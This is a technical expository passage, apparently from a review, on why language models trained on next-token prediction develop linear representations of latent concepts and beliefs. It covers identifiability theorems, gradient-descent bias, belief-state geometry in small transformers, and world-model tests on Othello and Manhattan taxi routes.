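The matrix on the right does not depend on $x$, so a single linear map turns every representation in one model into the corresponding representation in the other. The diversity condition is that the matrices be invertible, which requires at least $M+1$ tokens whose unembedding rows point in sufficiently different directions. For the smaller BERT, that is 769 tokens out of 30,000. Roeder and colleagues consider the condition mild because randomly initialised weights satisfy it with probability one.

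In the cooking and chemistry corpus, such a map preserves the information about which topic is likelier but changes how to read it from the coordinates. Suppose one model has the unembedding rows (1, 0) for "pan", (0, 1) for "acid" and (0, 0) for "salt". After the word "pan", its representation has to be (0.080, −0.875), because these are the log ratios of the probabilities of "pan" and "acid" to that of "salt". If another model has the rows (1, 1), (1, −1) and (0, 0) instead, its representation has to be (−0.398, 0.478). The second model's coordinates are always half the sum and half the difference of the first model's. The sign of its second coordinate therefore shows which topic is likelier, whereas in the first model one has to subtract one coordinate from the other to find this.

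So the objective determines whether a linear classifier can find the topic, but not which neuron carries it or whether any single neuron does. A linear map keeps parallel differences between vectors parallel, but it can change lengths and angles. Two contexts can therefore have similar representations in one model and dissimilar ones in another, even if both models make identical predictions, at least when similarity means the angle between vectors.

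The theorem covers both GPT-2 and BERT, where $x$ is the preceding text in GPT-2 and the damaged text in BERT. But it compares models that share the same conditional distributions, so it doesn't imply that a linear map connects GPT-2 to BERT. The theorem doesn't cover word2vec, a method for training word vectors, because word2vec applies a further nonlinearity to the scores.

Real models never match each other's predictions exactly, so Roeder and colleagues measured how well linear maps could align the representations of four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The last layers were much more alike than the three earlier layers they examined, as one would expect if the softmax is responsible for the similarity. In an experiment on image patches, independently trained networks became more similar with longer training, more data and greater network width.

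### Directions that the output ignores

The four GPT-2 models have representations of different lengths, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) removed both the equal-length requirement and the diversity condition.

Suppose we add a third coordinate to the toy model and give all three tokens the same unembedding value for it. The coordinate then adds the same amount to every token's score, so it could hold the number of letters in the text, or random noise, without affecting any prediction. Marconato and colleagues separate the part of the representation that affects the output from the part that does not. They prove that if two models make the same predictions, an invertible linear map relates the parts that affect the output, even if the full representations differ in length. The rest is unconstrained, so vectors that form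 a parallelogram in one model may not form one in another model that makes the same predictions.

Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties are shared by all models with the same output distribution. For example, suppose the question "Is the text written in English?" is appended to each passage. A model has the linear property if a flat boundary in its representation space separates the passages for which "yes" is the likelier next token from those for which "no" is. The paper brings several such properties into one framework, in which a matrix represents a relation (such as "plays", between Jimi Hendrix and the guitar) and multiplying a vector by the matrix applies the relation. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, these properties hold either in all models with a given output distribution or in none of them. This explains why a linear pattern found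 in one good model tends to appear in others, but not why any of them has the pattern.

*Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* gives an extreme example of the freedom in ignored directions. The hidden state has two parts, a predictive sufficient statistic and a component that takes an independent random step at every token. The unembedding reads only the statistic, so the token loss is as low as it can be. Some recent systems, however, feed their hidden state back in as the next input without producing a token in between. If the model in the example did this, its expected squared error in predicting its own future state would grow by the same amount at every step, reaching eight times the one-step error after eight steps, and this would not show in the token loss.

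If a probe reads information from a direction that has no effect on the output, another model with the same predictions might not have that information there. The diversity condition rules out such directions, because its $M$ independent unembedding difference vectors span the whole representation space. But it still allows directions with a very small effect, which the loss constrains only weakly.

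### From token scores to log posteriors

Neither identifiability result involves a latent variable. Liu and colleagues bring one in through their assumption that the context and the next token are related only through the concepts $c$. Bayes' rule then gives, for any possible combination of concepts,

$$p(c\mid x,y)=\frac{p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid c)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(c\mid x)+\log p(y\mid c)-\log p(c\mid x,y)$$

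The left side does not contain $c$, so the equation holds for every combination, and it still holds if we average the right side over combinations with any weights that sum to one. Liu and colleagues use $p(c\mid y)$, the probability of each combination given the next token alone:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_c p(c\mid y)\log p(c\mid x)+b_y-h_y(x)$$

Here $b_y=\sum_c p(c\mid y)\log p(y\mid c)$ depends only on the token, and $h_y(x)=\sum_c p(c\mid y)\log p(c\mid x,y)$ depends on the context as well. Now subtract the same equation for a reference token $y_0$. For a perfect predictor, the left side becomes $(u_y-u_{y_0})\cdot f(x)$. Repeating this for $M$ tokens gives

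$$D^\top f(x)=L\,\ell(x)+b-h(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the list of log posteriors $\log p(c\mid x)$, with one entry for each combination of concepts. The vectors $b$ and $h(x)$ now hold differences from the reference token. The matrix $L$ has one row per token and one column per combination, and its entries are the differences $p(c\mid y_j)-p(c\mid y_0)$. If $D$ is invertible, then

$$f(x)=A\,\ell(x)+b'-(D^\top)^{-1}h(x),\qquad A=(D^\top)^{-1}L$$

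with $b'=(D^\top)^{-1}b$. Without the last term, the representation would be a linear function of the log posteriors plus a constant. This would tie together all three kinds of evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. Suppose that two contexts differ in one yes-or-no concept and that each settles nearly everything else. The difference between their representations would then be a multiple of one fixed direction, which depends on $A$. Adding a multiple of that direction would amount to changing the posterior for the concept, and a linear probe could read the posterior back.

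The equation is exact, but its error term also depends on the context, so the argument requires that term to be small. Liu and colleagues give three conditions, using $\varepsilon$ for the probability that the concepts are not the most likely combination given the context and the next token.

- The diversity condition is the one above: enough tokens have unembedding rows that differ in independent ways.
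- The total-variation condition concerns what a token reveals without its context. Total variation is a distance between probability distributions that runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. For the tokens used in the proof, the distributions over concepts given each token must be so close that their distance shrinks faster than $1/|\log\varepsilon|$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.
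- The coverage condition concerns a token together with its context. Replacing the reference token with another may change the log probability of any relevant combination by at most $\delta$, and $\delta$ must approach zero too.

Even without the error term, the representation would hold only a compressed version of the posterior. The matrix $A$ has one row per number in the representation and one column per combination of concepts. With fifteen yes-or-no concepts, which have 32,768 combinations, and a representation of 768 numbers, the list of log posteriors can change in at least 32,000 independent ways without changing $A\,\ell(x)$. $A$ preserves the differences that affect the relative probabilities of tokens and discards the rest.

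### Whether the error vanishes faster than the signal

For the case $\varepsilon=0$, where context and token together determine the concepts, Liu and colleagues conclude that the error term is exactly zero. Their proof has a gap because it evaluates $\log p(c\mid x,y)$ only at the true combination of concepts, where the probability is 1 and the logarithm is 0. But $h_y(x)$ is an average over every combination that is possible given the token alone. If the token is compatible with several, all but one of them contribute the logarithm of zero.

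For small but positive $\varepsilon$, the proof arrives at an error in each token equation of at most about

$$2\,\text{TV}\,|\log\varepsilon|+\delta$$

where TV is the total-variation distance. (This treats the probability of each unlikely combination as about $\varepsilon$. With many combinations, some could be far less probable than that, and the error could be larger.) Under the total-variation condition the bound goes to zero. However, the same condition shrinks the signal, because the entries of $L$ are the differences that the total-variation distance adds up. If the context alone leaves about $\varepsilon$ of probability on each alternative, each entry of $L\,\ell(x)$ is at most about $\text{TV}\,|\log\varepsilon|$. That is half of the first part of the error bound. The inverse of $D^\top$ multiplies both terms, so it does not favour the signal. The theorem therefore shows that the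 error becomes small but not that it becomes small relative to the part of the representation that varies with the posterior.

The coverage condition is more restrictive than it looks. By Bayes' rule, the change in log probability that it limits equals

$$\log\frac{p(y_j\mid c)}{p(y_0\mid c)}-\log\frac{p(y_j\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}$$

If this never exceeds $\delta$, the log ratio of the two tokens' probabilities can differ by at most $2\delta$ between any two contexts that share a relevant combination of concepts. As $\delta$ approaches zero, the tokens' relative probability becomes the same in all of those contexts. With a fixed, invertible $D$, the approximation then holds mainly because the representation hardly varies.

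In the toy corpus, the tokens "pan" and "acid" do carry information. The probability of cooking is 5/6 given "pan" alone and 1/6 given "acid" alone, so the total-variation distance is 2/3 and the condition fails. By symmetry, the constant for this pair of words is zero. The signal is then two thirds of the log posterior odds, and it should match the log ratio of the probabilities of "pan" and "acid" as the next word.

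| Pans minus acids so far | Posterior for cooking | Signal | True log ratio | Error term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.833 | 1.073 | 0.956 | 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.962 | 2.146 | 1.435 | 0.711 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 3.219 | 1.572 | 1.647 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 5.365 | 1.608 | 3.757 |

As the evidence for cooking accumulates, $\varepsilon$ approaches zero and the error grows without limit. This happens because the log posterior odds rise by 1.609 with every extra "pan", but "pan" can never be more than five times as likely as "acid", even when the topic is certain. A representation that only has to predict the next word does not need to distinguish near-certainty from still greater certainty. In this example, the linear formula works best when the posterior is close to even.

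The formula is exact if every token reveals the full combination of concepts behind it. In that case, $p(c\mid y)$ puts all its weight on one combination, which therefore has probability 1 given $x$ and $y$, so the error term is zero. The total-variation distance between two tokens with different concepts is then 1, the opposite of what the theorem's condition requires. Such a language would need at least as many tokens as combinations of concepts.

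A linear classifier can work well even when the log-posterior formula doesn't hold. In the toy corpus, the sign of the log ratio between "pan" and "acid" always indicates the more likely topic, so the best possible classifier is linear in the representation even in the rows of the table where the formula is badly wrong. Classification accuracy is therefore hard to use as a test of the formula.

### Tests on simulated data and trained models

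Liu and colleagues began with artificial data. They generated yes-or-no latent variables with random causal links between them, then turned the variables into a longer list of yes-or-no observations. A small network learned to predict one hidden observation from all the others. A linear classifier trained on the network's representations became more accurate as the number of observations increased. The results held for four to eight latent variables and for sparse and dense causal graphs.

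Although the paper is about next-token prediction, this task is masked prediction with a single gap, since the network can use observations on both sides of the hidden one. The derivation never uses the order of the text, so it applies equally to masked models, but the simulation did not test anything specific to causal models. The simulation also measured only classification accuracy. With at most eight yes-or-no variables, there are at most 256 combinations, so the researchers could have calculated the true log posteriors and compared the representations with them directly.

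For trained models, the researchers used 27 yes-or-no concepts from earlier work, each with between 4 and 228 word pairs that ideally differ only in that concept, such as "accept" and "accepts", "actor" and "actress", "Austria" and "Vienna", or "April" and "avril". For every concept, they calculated the average difference between the paired representations. They also trained a linear classifier to separate the two sides of the pairs. If concepts are directions, each classifier should line up with its own concept's difference vector and not with the other 26. The product of the matrices of normalised differences and normalised classifier weights should therefore be close to the identity matrix.

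The products for the Llama 2, Pythia, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 models had roughly this form. Because the classifiers and the difference vectors came from the same words, the agreement might have been automatic. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the test, using half of the pairs for the classifiers and the other half for the difference vectors, and compared the result with that of classifiers trained on shuffled labels. The diagonal pattern remained, and it also appeared for eight other concepts, including good versus bad and authentic versus fake.

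This is good evidence that the concepts have consistent and distinct directions, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because a classifier trained on two groups that differ by a roughly constant vector will tend to align with that vector, whatever function of the posterior produced it. The small off-diagonal entries are also partly expected, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

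The researchers also tried to check the theorem's conditions on real representations. They scaled the outputs of the 27 probes to sum to one and used the result as a stand-in for the posterior. The total-variation distances ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. Multiplied by $|\log\varepsilon|$, they stayed below 0.09, which the researchers took as a sign that the error is negligible. But their estimate of $\varepsilon$ was 0.75, even though it came from the most concentrated 5% of cases. The logarithm is small because 0.75 is close to 1, whereas the theorem concerns values close to 0. With the same distances and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, the largest product would be about 1.35. The probe outputs are also a rough substitute for the posterior, since tense and gender are separate concepts, not competing values of one variable.

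Their last test used sparse autoencoders. These networks are trained to rebuild a representation from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. If the log-posterior formula holds and a feature has isolated one concept, the exponential of that feature should track the concept's posterior. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 32,768 features, on the last layers of three Pythia models. Then they searched for the feature that best matched each probe's estimated probability. The correlation averaged over the 27 concepts was below 0.8 for every kind of autoencoder and every model size. On the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the averages ranged from 0.70 to 0.77, with the highest for a variant the researchers had designed themselves.

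Results for individual concepts varied widely. On that model, their own variant reached 0.995 for pronouns and possessives ("he" and "his") but only 0.51 for things and their parts ("bus" and "seats"). The pronoun concept has just four word pairs, and with so many candidate features, a close match can easily arise by chance. The lower figure could mean that the autoencoder failed to separate the concepts, that the probe's output is a poor estimate of the posterior, or that the model does not store this relation as a single direction.

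The theorem covers only the last layer, where the softmax argument applies. It does not explain why, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, other researchers have often found linear concepts in the middle layers, including some that fade or change before the output.

### Separating one concept from another

A log posterior over every combination of concepts is an awkward thing to look for, because nobody can label 32,768 combinations. *Concept Component Analysis* extends the theorem to individual concepts. If the context settles nearly all the concepts, the posterior over combinations is approximately the product of the posteriors for each concept. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the representation becomes approximately

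$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1\mid x);\dots;\log p(z_k\mid x)\big]+b$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are the separate concepts and each contributes one log probability per possible value. For fifteen yes-or-no concepts, $A$ now has 30 columns instead of 32,768. The price is an assumption that excludes many of the cases in which inference is interesting, such as the article beginning "The race", where the text leaves real doubt about the subject. The paper also keeps a version of the total-variation condition, so the question about the size of the signal remains.

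Recovering the individual log posteriors means undoing the mixture without knowing $A$, and many decompositions give the same representations. The ambiguity is worse when there are more concepts than dimensions in the representation. The paper's method chooses among the decompositions by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any one context. An ordinary sparse autoencoder applies this assumption by pushing most features towards zero, but a log probability of zero means that the concept is certainly present. The new method therefore applies the assumption to the exponentials of the features. The researchers tested 12 variants on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and report better results than with sparse autoencoders, including on 113 downstream datasets.

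### What gradient descent adds

Identifiability arguments describe the optimum of the training objective, regardless of how the network reached it. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that the training algorithm also matters. When many solutions fit the data equally well, gradient descent tends to reach particular ones, a tendency called its implicit bias.

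Their model of text is simpler than that of Liu and colleagues. Concepts are yes-or-no variables, and each token corresponds to exactly one combination of them, so the next token determines the value of every concept. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token might be "king" or "queen".

Suppose that the odds of male to female were the same in every context that leaves gender open. A model with the right probabilities would then satisfy

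$$(u_{\text{king}}-u_{\text{queen}})\cdot f(x)=(u_{\text{man}}-u_{\text{woman}})\cdot f(x)$$

for all of these contexts, because both sides equal the same log odds. The two difference vectors must therefore agree in every direction that such contexts span. This gives parallel differences without any appeal to the training algorithm, but the assumption is unrealistic, since the odds of a male word are different after "The nurse is a" and "The plumber is a". Jiang and colleagues call it stringent themselves. In their simulations, linear structure appeared even with randomly chosen dependencies between concepts, so something else had to be contributing.

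Their other explanation starts from contexts that settle the concept. If a context fixes gender as male, the probability of "queen" should be zero. A softmax cannot produce an exact zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" apart and never finishes. Write $v$ for the difference $u_{\text{king}}-u_{\text{queen}}$. With one context for each gender, a simplified version of the loss is

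$$\exp(-v\cdot f_{\text{male}})+\exp(v\cdot f_{\text{female}})$$

The loss for $u_{\text{man}}-u_{\text{woman}}$ has the same form and uses the same two context vectors. Suppose the context vectors are (1, 0) for male and (0, −1) for female, and the differences start out perpendicular, at (2, 0) for "king" and "queen" and (0, 1) for "man" and "woman". Gradient descent increases both coordinates of both differences, and it increases the smaller coordinate faster. As the differences grow, their starting points matter less, and both end up pointing along the diagonal, the direction that separates the two contexts by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues prove that the differences for all pairs align this way in the limit.

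The proof keeps the context vectors fixed, replaces the cross-entropy with an exponential loss and considers only one part of the full training problem. It also depends on probabilities that are exactly zero, which are hard to find in natural text. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) also fixes the context vectors but analyses the cross-entropy itself, for contexts that only some tokens ever follow. Among the tokens that do follow a context, gradient descent makes the differences between scores equal to the log odds in the data. In the remaining directions the weights grow without limit. The algorithm determines their direction, which approaches the one with the largest margin between tokens that occur and tokens that do not.

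The training algorithm may also explain why the angles between representations often reflect meaning in real models. Identifiability cannot explain this, because the loss does not constrain those angles. Jiang and colleagues show that, in their model, gradient descent can lead to nearly perpendicular directions for independent concepts.

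## Causal models trained on data whose latent variable is known

Nobody can calculate the true posterior for a real newspaper article, so experiments on natural text cannot show how close a network comes to it. Researchers can calculate it for data they generate themselves. Zhang and colleagues created data sources for the three cases they had analysed mathematically, and calculated what a perfect predictor must retain after each token. They then trained small transformers to predict the next token and used linear probes to look for that quantity.

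A transformer, the type of network behind both GPT and BERT, keeps one vector for each position in the text and adds to it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention first adds information from other positions (only earlier ones in a causal model), and then a small network adds the result of processing each position separately. The transformers in these experiments had three layers and vectors of 128 numbers.

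### What the network keeps from a list of numbers

The first sources were exchangeable. One of them drew every number in a sequence from the same normal distribution, whose mean and variance differed from sequence to sequence. The probes recovered both from the vector at the last position. Recovering the mean is weak evidence that the network infers the whole distribution, since its best guess at the next number is close to the mean of the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues regard the variance as better evidence. But by their account the loss in this experiment rewards only a good guess at the mean, so a theory about what prediction requires does not easily explain why the network also encodes the variance.

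The probes also worked on data unlike the training data. The researchers trained a network on sequences with means around 1 and tested it on more widely spread sequences with means around 5. For coin flips, the training coins came up heads about 20% of the time on average and the test coins about 80%. A network that had only stored typical sequences and their summaries should have failed these tests.

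A vector of 128 numbers is also large enough to hold a copy of a short sequence, from which a probe could compute the mean. The researchers therefore probed the vector at the tenth position for each of the first ten numbers. They recovered the tenth number perfectly but the other nine only roughly, although probes recovered the mean and standard deviation accurately from the same vector. Some correlation with the earlier numbers was inevitable, because each number in a sequence carries information about the distribution they were all drawn from.

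### A control for the probe

The second kind of source was a hidden Markov model with four hidden states and 64 tokens. After $n$ tokens, the probe recovered with about 91% accuracy the posterior over the state that would produce token $n+1$.

This figure alone does not rule out the possibility that the network keeps so much information about its context that a probe could find almost anything. Testing this requires a second target that is about as complex as the first and depends on the same tokens, but is useless for predicting the next token. Both targets would be easy to recover if the network had kept everything, so if a probe finds only the useful one, the training objective is the likely reason.

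Zhang and colleagues used the output of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence of hidden states for a whole observed sequence. They also tried reading each target one token later. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over ten runs.

| Target | Vector after token $n$ | Vector after token $n+1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior for state $n+1$, given tokens 1 to $n$ | 90.8 | 66.6 |
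| Posterior for state $n+1$, given tokens 1 to $n+1$ | 53.2 | 86.5 |
| Viterbi state $n+1$ | 59.8 | 80.8 |

The probe reached 91% for the posterior and only 60% for the Viterbi state from the same vector. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the Viterbi state depends on token $n+1$, which the network has not yet received, so no representation could contain all of the answer.

The top right cell offers a cleaner control. The posterior given tokens 1 to $n$ depends only on tokens the network has already processed, but it is out of date once token $n+1$ arrives, because predicting token $n+2$ requires a new one. Accuracy falls to 66.6%, though it varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20.9 points. The information may still be present despite the drop. One could recover the old posterior from the updated one by dividing out the evidence from the latest token, but a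 linear probe cannot do this division. The network apparently keeps the current posterior in a form that is easy to read, but not the old one.

### Finding one rectangle among 784

In the third experiment, the latent variable was a rectangle whose edges lay on a grid of eight vertical and eight horizontal lines. There are 28 ways to choose the left and right edges and 28 ways to choose the top and bottom, so the variable had 784 possible values. The source picked a rectangle and then produced random points inside it.

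Any rectangle that leaves out a point has a posterior of zero. Among the rest, the posterior is proportional to $1/\text{area}^n$ after $n$ points, so it quickly concentrates on the smallest. After 20 points that all fit in a 3-by-3 square, that square is 315 times as probable as a 3-by-4 rectangle that contains it.

With evenly spaced grid lines, the probe's accuracy was 87.3% after 20 points and 99.5% after 50. With alternating wide and narrow gaps between the lines, it was 66% after 20 points and 88.5% after 50. The narrow strips make the task harder for any observer because the points often miss them. But after 20 points, an observer who always chose the smallest possible rectangle would still be right more than 90% of the time, compared with about 98% with even spacing. Most of the probe's 34% error rate after 20 points with uneven spacing must therefore come from the transformer or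 from the probe itself, which must separate 784 classes using 128 numbers.

### One belief update, worked by hand

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tests a more detailed prediction, that the arrangement of all possible belief states appears inside a trained transformer. A belief state is the paper's term for the posterior over the hidden states.

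One of their examples is a source that repeats a cycle of three steps, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. It has three hidden states, according to which step comes next. An observer who does not know where in the cycle the sequence began starts with a belief of ⅓ in each. Write the belief as a row vector $\eta$, and let $T^{(x)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that the source, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. After token $x$, the new belief is

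$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that the denominator is the probability of seeing $x$.

Suppose the first token is 1. The "1" step is twice as likely as the random step to have produced it. The source then moves on one step, so it is now at the random step with probability ⅔ and at the "0" step with probability ⅓. The "0" step always produces a 0, and the random step does so half the time. The probability that the next token is a 0 from the "0" step is therefore ⅓, and the probability that it is a 0 from the random step is ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. If the next token is 0, dividing each of these by their total, ⅔, gives a probability of ½ that the source is now at the "1" step and ½ that it is at the "0" step.

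| Tokens so far | Next step is "0" | Next step is "1" | Next step is random | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| 1, 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The contexts "1, 0" and "0, 1" give the same prediction for the next token but different beliefs. If the next token is a 0, the one after it must be a 1 in the first case and a 0 in the second.

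### The shape of the posterior inside a transformer

A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. For a source called Mess3, in which each of three states has its own most likely token and tends to persist, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on Mess3 sequences and used linear regression to map its final 64-number vectors to the correct beliefs. The mapped vectors reproduced the fractal, even when the regression was fitted on 20% of the inputs and only the other 80% were plotted. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, the regression mapped all the vectors to the centre of the triangle.

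Linear probes on Mess3 cannot distinguish a model that represents beliefs about the hidden state from one that represents only next-token probabilities. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that an invertible linear map connects the two in Mess3, so whenever a linear probe can find one, it can also find the other.

The second source that Shai and colleagues used avoids this problem. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer can have 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state, many of which imply the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the beliefs that the regression recovered from the transformer closely matched the distances between the true beliefs ($R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.95) but poorly matched the distances between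 next-token predictions (0.31).

However, the regression worked only when the researchers joined the vectors from all the layers. The last layer alone did badly, which makes sense because training only requires that layer to give next-token probabilities. Joining the layers also gives the regression several times as many inputs, which makes a good fit easier. The researchers mention a hand-built transformer that solves the same task perfectly without a linear belief geometry, so the linear form must come from training, not from the task.

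### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Bayesian updating is sequential, because each belief depends on the one before it. Attention works on all positions at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025), a single-layer transformer trained on Mess3 handles this by treating each earlier token as separate evidence and adding up the corrections. If $S_d$ is the state after $d$ tokens, attention computes approximately

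$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid x_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big]$$

The weight on a token falls exponentially with its distance and depends very little on which token it is.

For the source with the three-step cycle, the sum is correct for some contexts but not others. After "0, 1", it correctly gives certainty that the random step is next. After "1, 0", it gives ⅔, ⅔ and −⅓ instead of the correct ½, ½ and 0. Separate corrections can overshoot because they leave out interactions between tokens. In the Mess3 transformer, the vectors after attention likewise form a fractal that differs from the true one, and the correct geometry appears only after the small network that follows.

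### Many latent variables at once

The joint posterior over many concepts has too many entries for most networks to give each its own dimension. If the concepts remain independent given the text, a separate posterior for each concept is enough. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which form a transformer learns. They ran five small sources side by side and gave each combination of outputs its own token, so the 432 tokens themselves did not show that there were five sources. A joint posterior would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate posteriors would vary in only 10 in total.

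The transformer's vectors had 120 numbers, and results were similar with 480, which would have been enough for the joint posterior. During training, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation fell to about 10, whereas the joint form would have needed 135. When the researchers made the sources interact, so that separate posteriors were no longer accurate, the networks still learned the separate form first and added dimensions later. The loss does not require this early preference for separate posteriors. Each posterior in these experiments corresponds one-to-one with a prediction for that source's next output, so, as with Mess3, the result concerns how the network arranges information, not whether it keeps more than next-token probabilities.

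### Beliefs in large pretrained models

Balcells and colleagues looked for the same geometry in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters, all trained on ordinary data. For each of 40 hidden Markov models, they prompted every language model with 20,000 generated letters and fitted linear probes once its predictions had settled. The best layer gave an $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the language model and the hidden Markov model.

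Those figures are somewhat weaker evidence for the theory than they appear, because for three of the four families of source, $R^2$ was also surprisingly high on control sequences in which each letter depended at most on the one before it. The comparison with theory is more informative. The probes generally found information beyond the next-letter probabilities when those probabilities did not determine the beliefs, and found none when they did.

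The researchers also replaced the part of the vector that encoded the current belief with the encoding of a different one, in the last third of the layers and at the final ten positions. The model's prediction changed to match the new belief and was roughly as accurate as an unmodified model's would have been. Inserting an arbitrary belief did not have this effect. Since a belief includes the next-letter probabilities, the intervention may have worked through them alone, and the researchers leave open whether the other information in the belief affects later predictions. They also chose the sources for their low randomness and distinctive geometry.

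### Othello boards

In a board game such as Othello, the latent variable is the state of the board. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, so there are many possible states, but the list of moves so far determines the colour of every disc. The posterior over boards therefore puts all its weight on one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a GPT-style model on such lists, without ever showing it a board, until it reliably produced legal moves. They could then use probes to recover the board from the model's internal vectors, and non-linear probes did this much better than linear ones. When they edited the vectors to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to suit it.

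The need for non-linear probes depended on how the squares were labelled. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that Nanda and colleagues found that the model encodes each square as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, linear probes worked and simple linear edits changed the predicted moves. The two labellings contain the same information if you know whose turn it is, but converting between them requires swapping the colours on every second move, which no single linear map can do.

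The interventions are the strongest part of this evidence because they show that the model uses the encoding. The original study used 64 separate probes, one per square, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) objects that this cannot measure whether the squares form a meaningful whole, but its own experiments on a wider range of models support the hypothesis. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), even a model with a single layer and a single attention head made legal moves about 95% of the time.

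### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested models only through their outputs. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. The state is the current intersection together with the destination. Their compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same state. Their distinction test checks whether, when two routes lead to different states, the model allows the continuations that distinguish those states.

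The table compares models trained on shortest routes and on random walks. The last row gives the share of true distinguishing continuations that the model accepted in the right place.

| Test | Shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear probe finds the intersection | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction | 0.20 | 1.00 |

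The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new journeys. But when the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with other legal ones, only 69% of its routes remained valid, and with 10% replaced, fewer than one in ten did. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were random detours. Even so, a map reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets and flyovers.

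The same tests help explain the Othello results. Vafa and colleagues applied them to Li and colleagues' two models. The model trained on synthetic games scored at least 0.98 on every measure. The one trained on championship games scored zero for compression and 0.27 for the measure of distinction in the table, and random detours at a 10% rate reduced its share of valid games to 5%. Synthetic games cover a wide range of positions, most of which champions avoid.

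Some of what these tests count as incoherence may be correct prediction. A perfect predictor of championship games should give very little probability to legal moves that no champion would make, and the order of the opening moves may carry information about the players that the board does not. The compression test is also strict. A model fails if it accepts even one continuation after one route but not the other, where accepting means giving every step a probability above 1%. Lowering this threshold to 0.01% raises the random-walk model's compression score from about 0.5 to 0.79 and leaves its distinction score at 0.97, but the shortest-route model still scores only 0.36 on compression and 0.29 on distinction.

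### How good predictions and a faulty map can coexist

Training minimises the average loss, so a distinction the model misses adds to its excess risk in proportion to how often it affects the next token. Suppose the distinction matters in one context out of a thousand, and in those contexts the model puts half its probability on an impossible token. The loss in those contexts rises by 0.69 nats, but the average loss rises by only 0.0007 nats.

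Vafa and colleagues give the extreme example of a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full. A model that gives all seven columns equal probability at every turn contains no information about the board, but it predicts a legal move for over 99% of positions because a move is illegal only when its column is full. If the players choose at random among the open columns, the model's probabilities are exactly right until the first column fills up.

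Small errors can also stay hidden in whole routes. Journeys in the shortest-route data average about 41 tokens, so a model that made an illegal turn once in a thousand steps would still complete 96% of them without a mistake. Detours expose the errors because they often put the model in positions that almost never occur in the training data and therefore contribute almost nothing to the loss.

A probe can succeed despite all this. Its success shows that the vector encodes the current intersection in most ordinary contexts, but the vector may also encode some information about the route that led there, and that information can affect the prediction. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make an implied world model look sound when it is not.

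### What carries over to a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on sequences makes related tasks easier to learn. A transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas omitted the distance between planet and sun.

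Part of this failure is due to the data. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so a list of positions contains little evidence about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's formula. But the positions do show how the acceleration changes with distance, and the transformer's answers did not consistently reflect that either.

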